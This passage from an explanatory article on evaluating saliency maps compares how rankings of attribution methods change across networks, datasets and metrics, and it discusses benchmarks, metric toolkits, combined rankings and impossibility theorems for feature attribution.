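Each method's scores put the three images in the same order with black as with blur, so the correlation is 1. Yet A beats B on every image with black and loses on every image with blur. The high correlations therefore show that the same images are easy to disrupt with any replacement, but not that one replacement is enough for ranking methods.

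### New datasets and new networks

Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, measured how far rankings carry over. They ranked eight saliency methods by MoRF and LeRF, using six convolutional architectures and four datasets (ImageNet, Food-101, satellite photographs and photographs of places). They did not pair every network with every dataset, and the combinations they used gave 26 rankings. They called a rank correlation above 0.8 strong.

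The main comparison covers three architectures and three datasets. Each dataset allows three pairwise comparisons between architectures, which makes nine for MoRF and nine for LeRF. Comparing datasets with the architecture fixed gives the same counts.

| What changes | Strong correlations |
|---|---|
| Architecture | 2 of 18 |
| Dataset | 5 of 18 |
| Order of removal, MoRF or LeRF | 0 of 9 |

By MoRF, guided backpropagation ranked near the top for VGG-19 on ImageNet but third from last for the same network on Food-101. ROAD, the variant that hides the holes left by deleted pixels, didn't help, as its rankings were never strongly correlated across four combinations of network, dataset and removal order. This was a hard test for ROAD, which was meant to make MoRF and LeRF agree on the same network and came with no promise that rankings would carry over to another.

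Within a single training run, however, the rankings were almost the same. Duan and colleagues compared them for a ResNet-18 after 100, 150 and 200 epochs (passes through the training data) on the satellite photographs. Measurement noise would have disturbed these rankings too, so it is unlikely to be the only reason that rankings differ between networks. But the network changes little this late in training. Training the ResNet-18 again from a new seed would show whether its ranking belongs to the architecture or only to that one set of weights.

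Klein, Lüth and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. They report that rankings of saliency methods usually hold across datasets and architectures for the same type of data, except for LRP and the Grad-CAM family. Their benchmark, LATEC, tests 17 methods with 20 metrics, 11 of them for faithfulness, on photographs, three-dimensional scans and point clouds (objects represented by points in space).

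LATEC's result may differ from Duan and colleagues' because LATEC combines many metrics, whose individual quirks partly cancel out, while Duan and colleagues compared rankings from a single removal test. Two of the eight methods they tested, LRP and Guided Grad-CAM, also resemble LATEC's exceptions.

LATEC found much less agreement across metrics. The table gives some of the ranks for faithfulness on photographs, where 1 is best and 17 is worst. Expected Gradients is another name for Gradient SHAP, and LRP Attention combines relevance propagation with a transformer's attention weights.

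| Method | Pixel flipping | Deletion | Insertion | ROAD | Mean of all 11 metrics | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 5 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| Expected Gradients | 4 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 5.9 | 3.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 10 | 1 | 5 | 12 | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| LRP Attention | 1 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2 | 8 | 10 | 17 | 7.6 | 5.3 |

The last three methods have almost the same mean for very different reasons. LRP Attention ranks first on three of the 11 metrics and 16th or 17th on three others. Guided backpropagation ranks first on two metrics and last on ROAD. If a method's 11 ranks were drawn at random, their standard deviation would be a little under 5. The metrics agree somewhat more than that about DeepSHAP and less than that about LRP Attention. LRP Attention's ranks may vary so much partly because it works only on transformers, so its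 scores come from one architecture while most other methods' scores combine three.

Integrated gradients ranks first on deletion but tenth on pixel flipping, although these are two names for essentially the same test. The difference probably comes from details like the value that replaces removed pixels or the number of pixels removed at each step.

Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice because they find it consistently among the best for faithfulness and robustness. This holds for photographs, but on point clouds it ranked in the lower half for faithfulness, with a mean rank of 8.0 out of 14. On photographs it also came last on all three measures of complexity, which reward maps that concentrate on few pixels. Klein and colleagues distrust these measures because they treat each pixel separately and so penalise a map with one compact highlighted region.

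Rankings also changed with the dataset and the network in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, a 2026 computer-vision workshop paper by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues. It ranked 11 methods by six metrics on ImageNet and ten medical datasets, using ResNet-50, a vision transformer called ViT-Base, and CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had an average rank of 2.67 on ImageNet but 7.78 on CT scans. SmoothGrad ranked first on ResNet-50 for eye scans but last overall on ViT-Base.

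On the medical datasets, Grad-CAM ranked first overall for ViT-Base, while occlusion ranked first for CLIP. The two networks have the same architecture, so the difference suggests that training also affects which method ranks first. But with only one network of each kind, we don't know how much the ranking would differ between two separately trained copies of ViT-Base.

Average ranks can also mislead. On ViT-Base and ImageNet, Grad-CAM tied with a smoothed version of integrated gradients at an average rank of 3.33, although Grad-CAM's maps were nearly three times as sensitive to small changes in the image (0.40 against 0.15). Four of the six metrics remove or restore pixels, including two that Kowsar and colleagues classify as measures of localisation, so the average mostly reflects one kind of test.

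They also rescale every map to run from 0 to 1 before computing any metric. This doesn't affect deletion, which uses only the order of the scores, but it can distort infidelity, which also depends on their sizes. In the two-pixel example with one random pixel turned black, rescaling the gradient from (3, 1) to (1, 0) raises its infidelity from 0 to 0.485. The infidelity ranks in this benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to how the original maps would rank.

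### Toolkits, tests of metrics and combined rankings

One response to these conflicts is to have everyone compute the metrics the same way. Quantus, a toolkit that Hedström, Weber and colleagues released in 2022, collects metrics for faithfulness, robustness, complexity, randomization and other properties. Stassin and colleagues used it for their metrics, and LATEC builds on its code. Shared code removes accidental differences between studies, but researchers still have to choose settings such as the replacement value. Stassin and colleagues got conflicting rankings from Quantus when they changed only the replacement value.

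MetaQuantus, a later tool from the same group, tests the metrics. It checks whether a metric's scores hardly change after a trivial disturbance to the image or the network and change clearly after a severe one, as they should. This can identify metrics that are mostly noise or that respond to nothing. A metric could still pass while measuring the wrong thing. For example, the scores of a metric that measured only how smooth a saliency map is might hardly change after small disturbances and change a lot after large ones.

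Gevaert and colleagues ran a simpler check by repeating Sensitivity-n on the same map. This metric deletes random sets of n pixels and correlates the drops in the class score with the sums of the deleted pixels' saliency scores. With 100 random sets, the results on large photographs varied a lot between runs, because 100 is a tiny sample of the possible sets. They varied much less when random groups of whole regions were deleted instead. A better sample could therefore remove some of the disagreement between images or metrics.

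Duan and colleagues combine their 26 rankings into one, which they call Meta-Rank. For each pair of methods, they count the share P of the rankings in which the first beats the second. They then look for a score κ for every method such that, as nearly as possible,

κ₁ − κ₂ = log[P / (1 − P)]

Gradient × input came first with 2.32, followed by integrated gradients with 2.07 and DeepLIFT with 1.08. DeconvNet was last with −3.97. Under the formula, the 0.25 gap between the top two corresponds to a P of 56 per cent, so gradient × input would be expected to beat integrated gradients in only about 15 of the 26 rankings. Both scored far higher than DeconvNet, so it is much safer to prefer either of them to DeconvNet than to choose between the two. The formula fails if one method always beats another, because 1 − P is then 0.

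Duan and colleagues hope that the biases of individual settings will cancel in the combined ranking. But all 26 rankings come from removing pixels, and any bias they all share can't cancel. The combined ranking shows which method wins most often across these particular networks and datasets, which few users want to know. Someone with a DenseNet trained on satellite photographs would do better to look at the rankings for that network.

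Gevaert and colleagues therefore advise running a new benchmark for each use. They suggest these steps:

1. Choose a baseline that any real method should beat, such as a random map or an edge detector.
2. Choose metrics, if necessary after a pilot study that measures how the metrics correlate and how consistent each is across images.
3. Discard the methods that fail the parameter randomization test.
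4. Compute the chosen metrics for the remaining methods.
5. Keep the methods that significantly beat the baseline.
6. Compare the best ones in pairs, counting the share of images on which each wins.

The last step keeps a tiny average difference from looking decisive just because the sample is large. The pilot study carries a risk because a metric can rank methods consistently but incorrectly. In the experiment by Tomsett and colleagues, alpha for MoRF was higher when the ranking included the edge detector, simply because MoRF reliably ranked it low. The edge detector also contributed to LeRF's consistency, because LeRF reliably ranked it near the top.

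### When both rankings are right

Better code and larger samples can't remove every conflict, because two metrics may measure different things. Elisha and colleagues, in a 2026 AAAI paper, distinguish pointwise from contrastive explanations. A pointwise explanation shows why the classifier labelled an image "ship", while a contrastive one shows why it chose "ship" over another class, such as "truck".

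Suppose that the score for "ship" is 3x₁ + x₂, the score for "truck" is 3x₁, and both pixels are 1. Pixel 1 might show a large metal surface, which ships and trucks share, and pixel 2 a funnel. If there are only two classes, the softmax gives these probabilities:

| Image | Score for "ship" | Score for "truck" | Probability of "ship" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 3 | 0.73 |
| Pixel 1 removed | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |
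| Pixel 2 removed | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |

Pixel 1 contributes three quarters of the score for "ship", so a pointwise map should rank it first. But it contributes nothing to the choice between the classes, so a contrastive map should rank pixel 2 first. The pointwise map does better on a deletion test that records the class score, and the contrastive map does better on one that records the probability. Tomsett and colleagues measured probabilities, while Gevaert and colleagues measured scores. Two studies could therefore rank the same methods differently on the same network, even if both were done correctly.

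Which method is best can also depend on how much the image is changed. Yeh and colleagues' results on infidelity showed that the best method for very small changes may not be the best when whole pixels are removed.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) show in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a map designed to answer one question may reveal little about another. Their main result concerns saliency methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, such as integrated gradients and the Shapley value. A method is linear if its map for the sum of two functions is the sum of its maps for each function.

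Completeness alone is enough to show the problem for a classifier with one pixel. Let the baseline be 0 and the pixel value be 1. These three functions all rise from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image, so any complete method gives the pixel a score of 1:

| Function | Score from any complete method | Slope at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 |
| 2x − x² | 1 | 0 |
| 3x − 2x² | 1 | −1 |

Making the pixel slightly brighter would raise the first output, leave the second almost unchanged and lower the third. The saliency score is the same for all three, so we can't use it to predict how the output will change. By linearity, the same argument applies to images with many pixels.

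The theorem assumes that the classifier could be any function from a sufficiently rich set, which neural networks easily provide. No rule for reading the scores can then be guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the output responds to small changes near the image. This is a worst-case result, and trained networks may behave more regularly than the worst functions in the set, so the scores could still be informative in practice. The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which isn't complete and gives the slope directly. It also doesn't apply to the question that complete methods were designed to answer, which is how the output for the image differs from the output for the baseline.

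Bilodeau and colleagues recommend starting with a specific question and then running the classifier on inputs that answer it. For example, a researcher can test whether a ship classifier depends on the colour of the water by changing that colour in many photographs and recording the class scores. The test doesn't require a saliency map, though a map may have suggested looking at the water.
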